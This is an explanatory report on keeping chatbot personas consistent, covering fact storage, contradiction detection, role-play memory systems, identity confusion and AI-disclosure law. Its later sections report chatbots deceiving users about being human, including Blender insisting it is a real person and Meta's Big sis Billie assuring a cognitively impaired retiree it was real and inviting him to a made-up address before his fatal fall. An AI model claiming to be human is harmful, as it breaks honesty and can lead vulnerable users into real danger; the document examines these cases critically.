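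Rewriting is still attractive because people ask questions nobody has prepared for. NPCEditor scored 0.9 to 1.4 points lower than the other methods on relevance, out of 5. Talk to TR can respond to questions about the present day, which a fixed set of answers could hardly cover. For simple facts, ALICE uses a compromise, inserting the stored value into one of several prepared sentences.

The National Gallery of Denmark wanted its chatbot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen to write its own answers but be as safe as one that used stored answers. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) reports that the museum used RAG with a curated collection of sources and was confident that the chatbot could not say anything untrue. RAG alone can't guarantee that, since the model may still depart from its sources. Limiting the chatbot to those sources also left it unable to answer many questions, so the museum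 printed cards suggesting questions it could answer.

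## What happens when a fact is missing, changes or comes up indirectly?

Looking up facts works when a user asks a direct question and the answer is in the table. Emily's table has no answer to a question about sisters, and the program doesn't consult it when a user only mentions the weather. The table can also go out of date.

### When the table has no answer

Suppose a user asks, "Do you have any sisters?" The chatbot can decline to answer, invent an answer each time it is asked, or invent one and save it.

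Declining a question can't contradict anything, but a companion that declined every question outside its eight facts would be unsatisfying to talk to. Declining only when necessary is also hard. In the test from *Staying In Character*, one version of the system had the characters' memories of scenes but no separate store of facts. It correctly declined 93.1% of the questions its characters couldn't answer, but answered only 10.8% of the others correctly, probably because it declined most of those too.

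A chatbot that invents an answer each time a fact is missing can contradict itself. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending*, give the example of a chatbot whose persona includes two cats, a cabin by a lake and a love of kayaking, but nothing about family. When a user asked what its family was like, it said it was the grandfather of four children. When asked again, it said it might be single all its life.

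### Borrowing a fact that fits

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to borrow a suitable fact from another character. Their program searches a collection of persona sentences, picks one that answers the question without contradicting the chatbot's own persona, and gives it to the generator. It ranks the candidates with this formula:

Score = 0.75 × relevance + 0.25 × (1 − conflict) + 0.10 × entailment

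A classifier estimates how relevant the sentence is to the question. An NLI model compares the sentence with each line of the persona, and the formula uses the highest probability of conflict and the highest probability of entailment.

Suppose a user asks Emily where it grew up, and the program considers three sentences. The scores here are invented:

| Candidate | Relevance | Conflict | Entailment | Score |
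|---|---|---|---|---|
| I grew up near the sea. | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| I grew up on a farm in Texas. | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| I love noodles. | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

The program chooses the answer about the sea, which suits someone from Shenzhen. But a conflict can lower a score by at most 0.25, so if the collection had no better answer, the program would still choose the one that says Emily grew up in Texas.

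To test the method, Liu and colleagues took 1,595 conversations in which a person's reply used a sentence from the persona, then deleted that sentence. Their generator's replies had an average entailment score against the persona of 0.560 without a borrowed sentence and 0.670 with one. The definition leaves unclear whether the second score counts the borrowed sentence as part of the persona. If it does, some of the gain comes from repeating that sentence.

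The evidence for the conflict check is clearer. The replies' average conflict score was 0.304 when the program chose sentences by relevance alone and 0.214 when it used the full formula. A simple search for matching words scored 0.237, but only 35% of the sentences it found were relevant to the question, and irrelevant sentences are less likely to contradict anything. Even with the full formula, only 59% were relevant.

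A borrowed fact can also lead the generator to invent more. When a user asked one character whether it was married, the program supplied "I'm married", and the generator added a "wonderful husband" who appeared nowhere in the persona. The same reply from Emily would hint at its gender, which its makers had marked "Privacy".

*Persona Expansion with Commonsense Knowledge for Diverse and Consistent Response Generation* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that adds facts to a persona before anyone asks about them. The model writes 20 likely consequences of each persona sentence and is trained to avoid any that contradict that sentence or the rest of the persona. For example, an athlete is usually healthy, but not if another line mentions a leg injury. The training data includes contradictions made by swapping the consequences of opposite statements. Someone who loves Halloween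 may want to go trick-or-treating and someone who hates it may want to stay in, so pairing a love of Halloween with wanting to stay in gives the model a contradiction to avoid.

This approach works better for traits and wishes than for arbitrary facts. Living in Shenzhen may imply that Emily likes warm weather, but not how many sisters she has, so a person or program has to choose that number.

### Saving the answer

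Liu and colleagues tested single replies and left for later work how one borrowed fact affects the next. To stay consistent, the program would also have to save the fact. When a user asks directly about sisters, the program can save a value in the table and then answer from it, with no further analysis. But a chatbot also mentions new facts in passing, and the program has to find those in ordinary sentences.

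Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue*, trained a system to turn sentences like "I work as a receptionist in my day job" into triples like (I, has_profession, receptionist). A small language model, GPT-2, first writes ten possible triples. It can use only 39 relations, and when the sentence states the fact outright, it must take the value from the sentence's own words. A second model then picks the best triple.

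For facts stated outright, 68.0% of the system's triples were correct, and it found 52.4% of the facts, for an F1 score of 59.2. In a conversation with 100 such facts, it would save about 52 correct triples and 25 wrong ones. A wrong triple is worse than a single bad reply because the chatbot will repeat it whenever someone asks about that fact.

The test was strict, since a triple counted as correct only if all three parts matched the label. Some labels were also poor, and *Zero shot persona attribute extraction in dialogues* corrected 1,896 of the original dataset's triples by hand. Current language models would probably do much better than GPT-2. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues also removed numbers from the start of values, such as the 11 in "11 dogs", because they didn't need quantities for their purpose. Quantities matter a great deal for Emily, since a system trained this way could record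 that Emily has sisters but not how many.

*Dynamic Persona Generation through commonsense inference in dialogues* (Lee and Ko, 2026) describes a related system that generates persona facts from a speaker's earlier utterances and keeps the ones that contain new information. This should keep the record short, but the system still has to compare each new fact with the old ones. Otherwise, it may record on Monday that a speaker has two sisters and on Thursday that the same speaker has four.

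Where the program saves a fact also matters. If it saves Emily's sisters only in one user's history, the next user may hear about a brother. Saving them in the shared persona solves this, but then a single leading question, such as "How is your sister in Paris?", could change Emily for everyone. ALICE's author prevented such changes by keeping the chatbot's properties fixed. As a compromise, the program could keep invented facts in a separate list until Emily's makers approve them.

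### Facts that come up without a question

A user tells Emily, "It's snowing here!" The classifier correctly treats this as a general message, and the generator replies, "Same here, I've been shovelling all morning." Although the reply names no city, it contradicts Emily's table, which lists the chatbot's home as Shenzhen, where it almost never snows.

This is an implicit contradiction, which depends on additional common knowledge. A chatbot whose persona is vegetarian makes the same kind of mistake if it recommends its favourite steakhouse. Comparing triples may not catch it, because (I, diet, vegetarian) and (I, favourite_restaurant, steakhouse) have different relations. The program also needs the information that steakhouses mainly serve meat. Even then the contradiction is only likely, since a vegetarian may like a steakhouse for its meatless dishes.

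Implied facts are also harder to extract. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' examples include "I am in the 99th height percentile", which implies that the speaker is tall, and an ambition of "calling a ball game", which implies wanting to be an umpire. On a set of facts that the sentence doesn't state word for word, their system had an F1 score of 39.2, and more than half of the triples it extracted were wrong.

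Several research groups have tried to give chatbots the missing common knowledge. *Like hiking?* (2020) expands persona sentences with their likely implications, for example that someone who likes hiking probably enjoys nature. Adding these implications to the input didn't improve replies unless the model also learned to choose the relevant one.

In *PeaCoK*, Gao, Borges and colleagues (2023) built a graph of 102,097 facts about kinds of people, covering their characteristics, habits, goals, experiences and relationships. For example, a singer may have studied music at college. Two crowdworkers labelled each candidate fact, and a language model's label settled disagreements when it matched one of theirs. The workers disagreed on the main label for 36% of the candidates, which shows how uncertain such knowledge is. *PeaCoK* reports that the facts made a dialogue system's replies more consistent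 and engaging. But the facts are generalisations, and a particular singer may never have gone to college.

*PCoKG* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) adds a personality type to each link in the graph, because an introvert and an extrovert may react differently to the same event. With this graph, a chatbot's replies were more consistent with the reference replies in the dataset. This is weaker evidence of persona consistency than fewer contradictions would be, since a reply can differ from the reference and still fit the persona.

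### Finding and rewriting contradictions

*Constructing Commonsense Knowledge Graph for Persona Consistency* (2026) deals with implicit contradictions directly. It describes its graph, PersonaKG, as the first persona commonsense knowledge graph, although PeaCoK came out three years earlier. The researchers used PersonaKG to build PersonaCOM, a collection of dialogues with both explicit and implicit contradictions between a chatbot's replies. Their system looks for replies that conflict with earlier ones and rewrites them. Using both the graph and the rewriting system improved automatic scores by 12.20% and human ratings by 10.09% over using neither, but this comparison doesn't show how much the graph contributed on its own.

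According to OwnYourAI's summary of the same work, PersonaKG has 42,679 pairs of profile statements, of which 12,264 are inconsistent, and PersonaCOM has 26,084 dialogues. OwnYourAI sells AI services and had no part in the research. In the summary's example, a chatbot says it is 29 and not married, then answers "Yes" when the user asks whether it has kids. The system changes the second reply to "I do not have kids."

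The correction is questionable, because many unmarried 29-year-olds have children. If the chatbot's persona included a daughter, the rewrite would turn a correct answer into a false one. A system that rewrites replies therefore needs to check the persona first and use common knowledge only where the persona doesn't cover the question.

False alarms could also be a problem, as they are in routing. OwnYourAI reports 87.5% accuracy for the detector. If 5% of replies contained a contradiction and the detector were equally accurate on replies with and without one, nearly three-quarters of the rewrites would be unnecessary. Many of those might be harmless, but each could introduce an error.

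Another approach is to train the generator to work out what its persona implies before it replies. *ThinkPersona* (2026) uses interviews with real people to build 1,201 graphs of their lives, values and relationships. The researchers turned these graphs into 23,401 training examples, each with a question, reasoning and an answer. The trained model behaved more consistently than existing methods on three benchmarks. In Emily's case, such a model might reason that someone in Shenzhen wouldn't be shovelling snow, so no separate program would have to correct it.

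### Questions with missing words

Follow-up questions cause trouble because they depend on earlier messages. After Emily answers "Shenzhen", the user may ask, "And before that?" A classifier that reads only that message will probably send it to the generator, and Emily's KGQA module would also handle it poorly.

One remedy is to rewrite the message as a complete question, such as "Where did Emily live before Shenzhen?", before classifying it. The program could then find that the table has no earlier city and treat the fact as missing. Rewriting is less reliable when the message is ambiguous. For example, "My sister's a nurse. What about you?" could be a question about Emily's job or family.

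A program that checks or saves short replies must also read the questions they answer, because a reply like the "Yes" in the example about children contains no fact by itself.

### When a fact changes

Suppose Emily's makers move it from Shenzhen to Beijing. Changing one value in the table gives every later user the new answer. But a returning user may ask, "Didn't you say Shenzhen?", and if the table contains only Beijing, the earlier answer would look like a mistake. Storing dates with the facts would let the chatbot explain that it has moved. Storing a birth date, or an answer such as "Forever Young", avoids having to update an age every year.

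A program that updates facts from conversation also has to distinguish a change from an error. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AI YOU Town*, build profiles of real users from what they say. Their system leaves a field empty if there isn't enough evidence, and when two labels conflict, it keeps the one with stronger evidence. Keeping the better-supported label makes sense if someone misspoke, but less so if they have just moved, because the old city may have dozens of mentions and the new one only one.

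### Characters at a particular point in a story

The facts about a character in a novel change from chapter to chapter. A chatbot playing Harry Potter when he first finds the Mirror of Erised shouldn't mention anything that happens to him later. *DREAM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores a character's life as a graph of events in order, with an average of 32 events and 4,087 nodes. Some links lead from one event to the next, and others connect an action to the thoughts and feelings that caused it.

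DREAM first finds the events most similar to the current scene and treats the latest one as the present. It then searches only earlier events and uses the results to write a new character profile for that moment. If a match came from a chapter after the scene, DREAM would set the present too late, and the search could include spoilers.

Xiao and colleagues compared DREAM with ordinary retrieval of text passages, GraphRAG, and a fixed, detailed written profile. GPT-4o scored role-played conversations for consistency with the story, human-likeness, fidelity to the character and storyline quality. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

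| Model | Text passages | GraphRAG | Fixed profile | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.50 | 54.96 | 59.35 | 62.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.37 | 54.44 | 57.87 | 59.44 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 46.56 | 47.16 | 53.20 | 57.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 53.45 | 54.04 | 58.10 | 59.76 |

GraphRAG beat plain text by 2.5 points with GPT-4o but by less than a point with the other three models. The fixed profile did better than both, so storing information as a graph was not enough to produce good role-play. DREAM's time stamps seem to matter more. Without them, DREAM's score with GPT-4o fell to 58.18, slightly below the fixed profile's.

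Xiao and colleagues also wrote 600 scenes from 20 books to test whether characters revealed future events. With GPT-4o playing the characters, the judge preferred DREAM to plain text retrieval in 95.37% of comparisons, to GraphRAG in 91.43% and to the fixed profile in 82.19%. These margins are large, but they don't measure how often each system revealed future events.

On multiple-choice questions about characters' decisions, DREAM's advantage nearly disappeared. GPT-4o answered correctly 69.97% of the time with DREAM and 68.15% with GraphRAG. When the researchers gave the model the character's motivation, both scores rose above 94%. Stating the motivation helped the model predict decisions far more than a better way of storing events did. DREAM is also slower and more expensive to run than ordinary retrieval.

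### Recording who can know a fact

Two characters at the same point in a story may know different things, so ReverieMem, the system from *Staying In Character*, lists who could know each of the 12,468 facts in its graphs. A character is listed if they took part in the event, witnessed it or belong to an organisation that shares the information, or if everyone in that world knows it. The system also stores the cause of an event if the book gives one.

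The overall score is a harmonic mean of a character's accuracy on questions it should answer and its accuracy on questions it should decline, weighted by the number of each. ReverieMem scored 73.3, and a character profile with no retrieval scored 37.2. Plain text retrieval (18.9) and HippoRAG, a graph method (20.9), both scored well below the profile.

An inaccurate list can be worse than no list. Ignoring the lists lowered ReverieMem's score to 52.6, while shuffling them at random lowered it to 41.6. With random lists, characters lost access to facts they needed, and their accuracy on questions they should have answered fell from 68.1% to 30.5%.

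*Staying In Character* also compares stories written with ReverieMem to stories written with only a character profile. With gpt-5-mini, a judge found the ReverieMem stories more faithful to the character in more than 90% of comparisons. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge preferred them in 57.4% of comparisons when the model followed a script, but in only 30.4% when it didn't. Some models apparently play a character better from a profile alone.

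Emily is a single character with many users. If it stores what users tell it in one graph, a similar list could stop it from mentioning one user's divorce to another.

### Storing what a fact means to the character

The same fact can mean different things to different characters. In *From Facts to Insights*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who plays games late into the night. An ordinary memory system records the gaming, while a chatbot playing a psychologist might record it as a sign of fatigue. Their system, DualMem, saves both the fact and the character's interpretation and links them.

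The DualMem memory system was tested on RoleMemo, a collection of 20,244 questions that require a character to combine scattered facts. In one conversation, Ms Zhang has missed choir because of tuberculosis treatment, and her neighbours have been avoiding her. The user asks why she has stopped joining in community activities. With an ordinary memory system, the chatbot suggested that she was still recovering, whereas with DualMem it suggested that she was worried about how people saw her.

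The table compares DualMem with eight other memory systems and a baseline with no added memory. "Facts found" and "interpretations found" are the shares of relevant items that appeared in the top ten search results. GPT-5.1 scored the replies out of 5.

| System | Facts found | Interpretations found | Reply score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added memory | – | – | 3.76 |
| Eight other systems | 0.20–0.74 | 0.08–0.41 | 3.94–4.01 |
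| DualMem | 0.77 | 0.73 | 4.16 |

Three of the four systems that sort memories into a fixed hierarchy found 20% to 42% of the facts, and the fourth found 68%. Systems with a looser structure found 69% to 74%. This suggests that a rigid structure can lose facts that don't fit its categories, though the results don't directly compare graphs with plain text.

DualMem had some advantages in this comparison. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained its memory model on other RoleMemo conversations, while seven of the eight other systems used a much larger model without that training. GPT-5.1 both judged the systems and provided the training rewards for the best version of DualMem, though Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly the same scores as GPT-5.1 for the three systems it checked. Without the training, DualMem scored 4.02, about the same as the best of the other systems, so saving interpretations helped little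 until the model had learned to write good ones.

An interpretation can also be wrong, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that their system may make confident psychological claims based on little evidence. For a chatbot's own persona, storing interpretations separately from facts would be safer. If Emily says it misses the sea, a program might infer that Emily has left Shenzhen, but the program shouldn't change the city in the table.

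## How do deployed chatbots answer questions about what they are?

Commercial assistants such as Claude and Grok also have personal facts: a name, a maker, a version and the date their training text ends. Users ask about these facts, and also whether they are talking to a human. Answering that last question wrongly can do far more harm than naming the wrong home town.

### Facts in the system prompt

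Training is a poor source of facts about the chatbot itself. Developers collect most of the training text before they release the model, so the information in it about chatbots mostly concerns older ones. Developers can add the missing facts in a system prompt, which is text that the program places before the user's first message.

The Claude apps use a system prompt in every conversation to supply current information, such as which models and products Anthropic offers, according to the company's *System prompts*. A prompt for xAI's assistant that a user posted online opens with "You are Grok 3, built by xAI", which gives the assistant's name, version and maker (phrawzty, 2025, *Grok (x.ai) prompt*). System prompts also tend to give the date when the training data ends, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency*.

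Putting all the facts in the prompt worked well for the museum characters too, but the prompt has to be updated when the facts change. If xAI had used that April 2025 prompt unedited with a newer model, the assistant would probably have kept calling itself Grok 3.

Anthropic's prompt updates don't apply to its API, which other companies use to build their own products on Claude. So a company that builds a companion chatbot this way has to write the companion's facts itself.

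Published prompts let outsiders check whether a wrong answer came from the prompt or from the model. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that Anthropic began publishing its prompts in August 2024. The published record can be incomplete. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. xAI also publishes Grok's prompts, but when it blamed a prompt for a run of antisemitic posts, Willison found that one of the sentences it blamed was missing from the published history.

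### Models that name the wrong maker

Without such a prompt, or enough training on its own name, a model may misstate its name or developer. When a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes and denied that Google had. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent a user who wanted technical details to an OpenAI page. GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 when accessed through the API. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected these examples in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and tested 27 models for what they call identity confusion.

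The researchers gathered questions from the internet and had a language model reword them, producing 77 in all, such as "Who are you?" and "Who is your creator?" They questioned English-language models in Chinese and Chinese-language models in English, because some developers seemed to have trained their models on the obvious wordings. Another language model judged the replies. The researchers stopped questioning a model when it first gave a wrong identity or when the questions ran out.

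Seven of the 27 models (26%) got their identity wrong. Naming the wrong creator was the most common mistake, accounting for 63% of the cases. According to the study's text, five of the 15 open models and two of the 12 proprietary ones made identity errors, but one of its tables lists three proprietary models.

The 26% is the share of models that gave at least one wrong answer, not the share of answers that were wrong. A model that errs on 1% of questions, independently each time, has a 54% chance of at least one error in 77. A run without errors doesn't prove much either, since a model that errs on nearly 4% of questions would answer all 77 correctly about once in twenty attempts. The sample includes three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model that predates chat assistants, and all the others date from 2023 or 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

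Some users suspected that the models that misidentified themselves were copies of other models. Li, Zhuang and colleagues compared how often different models used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech when answering the same questions. Versions of one model resembled each other, while the suspected copies differed from the rest, so the researchers concluded that these were separate models that had made up their answers. The comparison can't rule out that a developer trained a separate model on text containing ChatGPT's replies. iFlytek blamed overlapping training data. If much of the text in which chatbots introduce themselves names OpenAI, then "OpenAI" is the consensus response, and a model may give it just as the Twitter model gave other people's home towns.

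By the time of the test, iFlytek had fixed the problem. Spark answered every question about its identity with the same short paragraph, which gives its name and maker and lists what it can do. It made no mistakes, but a single set answer can't address each particular question, so a user who asks how Spark is related to OpenAI learns only that iFlytek developed it.

In the study's survey, which had 208 usable responses, people rated how far they would trust a model after various kinds of mistake. Identity confusion lowered their trust more than logical errors or inconsistent answers did. The drop was largest for education and professional work and smaller for entertainment. Respondents were reacting to described scenarios, and they may be more or less forgiving when a chatbot they know makes the mistake.

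### Asking whether a chatbot is human

The correct answer to "Are you human?" is the same whatever a chatbot's persona, so a stored reply should work well. The program still has to recognise the question, however, and *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) contains more than 2,500 ways of asking it.

The researchers started with a grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from interchangeable parts. For example, two openings ("are you a" and "am i talking to a") and six endings (such as "robot", "chatbot" and "real person") give twelve questions. They then surveyed 34 people for other wordings and added those the grammar lacked, until it could produce more than 100,000 different sentences, of which they sampled 2,720.

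To make the task realistic, they added 3,400 messages that should not get the stored reply. Many share words with the real questions, such as "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?" Another 680 are ambiguous. For example, a user who asks "Are you a nice robot?" may already know the chatbot is a robot and be asking whether it is nice.

The best classifier, a version of the language model BERT, labelled 95.5% of the test messages correctly. For a harder test, Gros and colleagues collected 370 new messages from 31 other people. BERT's accuracy fell to 89.5%. It still identified 134 of the 143 real questions, but it misclassified wordings such as "r u an machine". The grammar, used as a list of patterns to match, identified only 68, even though it covered a hundred thousand sentences. ALICE's developers had the same difficulty with their rules.

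In January 2021, Gros and colleagues asked two commercial voice assistants, in text form, and Blender a question about what they are, using 100 different wordings. They ran Blender once with random human personas and once with a persona that included the line "i am a chatbot that knows i am not a person." The table shows how many of the 100 replies fell into each group.

| Reply | Alexa | Google Assistant | Blender | Blender with a chatbot persona |
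|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed it was not human | 15 | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| On the subject, but no confirmation | 1 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| "I don't know" or no answer | 62 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Incoherent or irrelevant | 20 | 14 | 10 | 27 |
| Claimed to be human | 2 | 0 | 70 | 28 |

The commercial assistants mostly failed to recognize the question, whereas Blender recognized it and usually answered falsely. When a user told it to admit that it was a bot, it replied, "I am not a bot, I am a real person." Blender was trained on conversations between people, who deny being robots.

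Stating in the persona that the system was a chatbot raised the number of replies confirming this from 8 to 43. But in 28 replies the chatbot still claimed to be human, and in another 25 it claimed to be both. These were also the easiest conditions, because the question opened the conversation, directly after the persona. The persona gave the maker as example.com, but in one reply Blender named Alexis Ohanian, a founder of Reddit.

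The 100 wordings include rare ones, so the counts don't show how often ordinary users would have got a false answer. Blender is long out of date, though the 2025 test of professional personas showed that newer models also often fail to disclose that they are AI when given a role.

Admitting it seems to cost a chatbot little. Gros and colleagues had 96 people rate possible replies from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Appropriate | Trustworthy | Friendly |
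|---|---|---|---|
| "I am human." | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| "Sorry, I don't know." | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| A whimsical answer from Alexa, comparing itself to the northern lights | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| "I am a chatbot." | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| The same, plus a sentence on its purpose | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Raters found the plain admission as friendly as the whimsical answer and much more trustworthy. However, the survey labelled each speaker "Chatbot", so the raters could see that "I am human" was false. Someone in a romantic conversation can't see that it's false, and may not want to hear the truth.

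### Big sis Billie

In 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man from New Jersey with cognitive impairments, had such a conversation on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie". Meta had developed this chatbot from an earlier persona made with Kendall Jenner. According to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He set out at night to catch a train and fell on the way. He died of his injuries three days later, as The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* also reports.

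Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that Meta's guidelines for generative AI allowed its chatbots to claim to be real, as Billie did. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, Meta declined to comment on the case, saying only that Billie was not Kendall Jenner and did not purport to be.

Billie's claims could have scored well on most of the consistency tests described earlier, because having an apartment fits the persona of a young woman and the chatbot kept to its story. The address and door code were fictitious, presumably the kind of detail a generator invents when the persona has no entry for it. An invented address does no harm in a story, but Wongbandue tried to go there.

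### What the law requires

Since then, disclosure rules have taken effect in California and the European Union. A 2018 California law already prohibited bots from misleading people about being artificial, but it covers only sales and elections, as Gros and colleagues explain.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed on 13 October 2025, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to display a clear notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. It defines these chatbots as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots and game characters that can talk only about the game are excluded. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell them that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.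 The act gives no separate start date for these duties, so under California's usual rule they took effect on 1 January 2026. Annual reports on how operators handle suicidal users begin on 1 July 2027. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

The notice clause deals with what the operator displays. It has no wording about what the chatbot must answer when a user asks.

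The European Union's *Art. 50 AI Act* requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The duty applies from 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It also describes a grace period to 2 December 2026, which covers only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market.

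The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, accept one prominent notice before the first exchange in most cases. Companion chatbots, to which users may become attached, will probably also need periodic reminders. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused about it. Calling the system an "assistant" does not count as disclosure.

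The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It can cover characters in a single-player game, where no other human could be taking part, but not realistic avatars in virtual reality. The guidelines also exclude simple automatic replies that involve no AI. The duty therefore might not apply to a chatbot built entirely from hand-written rules, like ALICE, but it would apply to Emily, which uses a trained classifier and generator.

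### When the persona is fictional

Emily can answer "Are you human?" from its own table because its persona is an AI. Most companion and role-playing characters are people, so they need two sets of facts, one for the character and one for the program. If Sgt Blackwell, the museum's simulated soldier, became a companion app, it should answer "Where did you grow up?" with facts about the character and "Are you a real person?" with facts about the program.

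A fixed reply to the second question, such as "I'm an AI playing a character", has advantages. Developers can write it once and check it against the law, and every user who triggers it gets the same true statement, which the generator can't soften or turn into a joke.

Using a classifier protects only the users whose questions it recognises. BERT missed 9 of the 143 real questions in the harder test, and a missed question would go to the generator, which might answer in character. A user who asks twice and gets conflicting answers may believe the one they prefer.

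Many questions also don't fit clearly into either set of facts. Gros and colleagues decided that "are you a mother?" and "do you have feelings?" should not trigger the stored reply, because "I am a chatbot" doesn't fully answer them. A companion that replies "Yes, two boys" says nothing false about its character but implies that it is human. The product is meant to give such replies to someone who chose the character and is enjoying the story, but they could mislead someone who has lost track of what they are talking to. The classifier receives only the text, so it can't check which of these users is asking.

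A chatbot can make a false claim without being asked a question. Billie's invitation was one example, and a program that checks only when a user asks "Are you real?" would have let it through. The Commission's second condition, that the person seems confused, would cover this case but is much harder for software to apply. The program has to judge the user's state of mind from the whole conversation, and the signs may be as ordinary as asking which train to catch.
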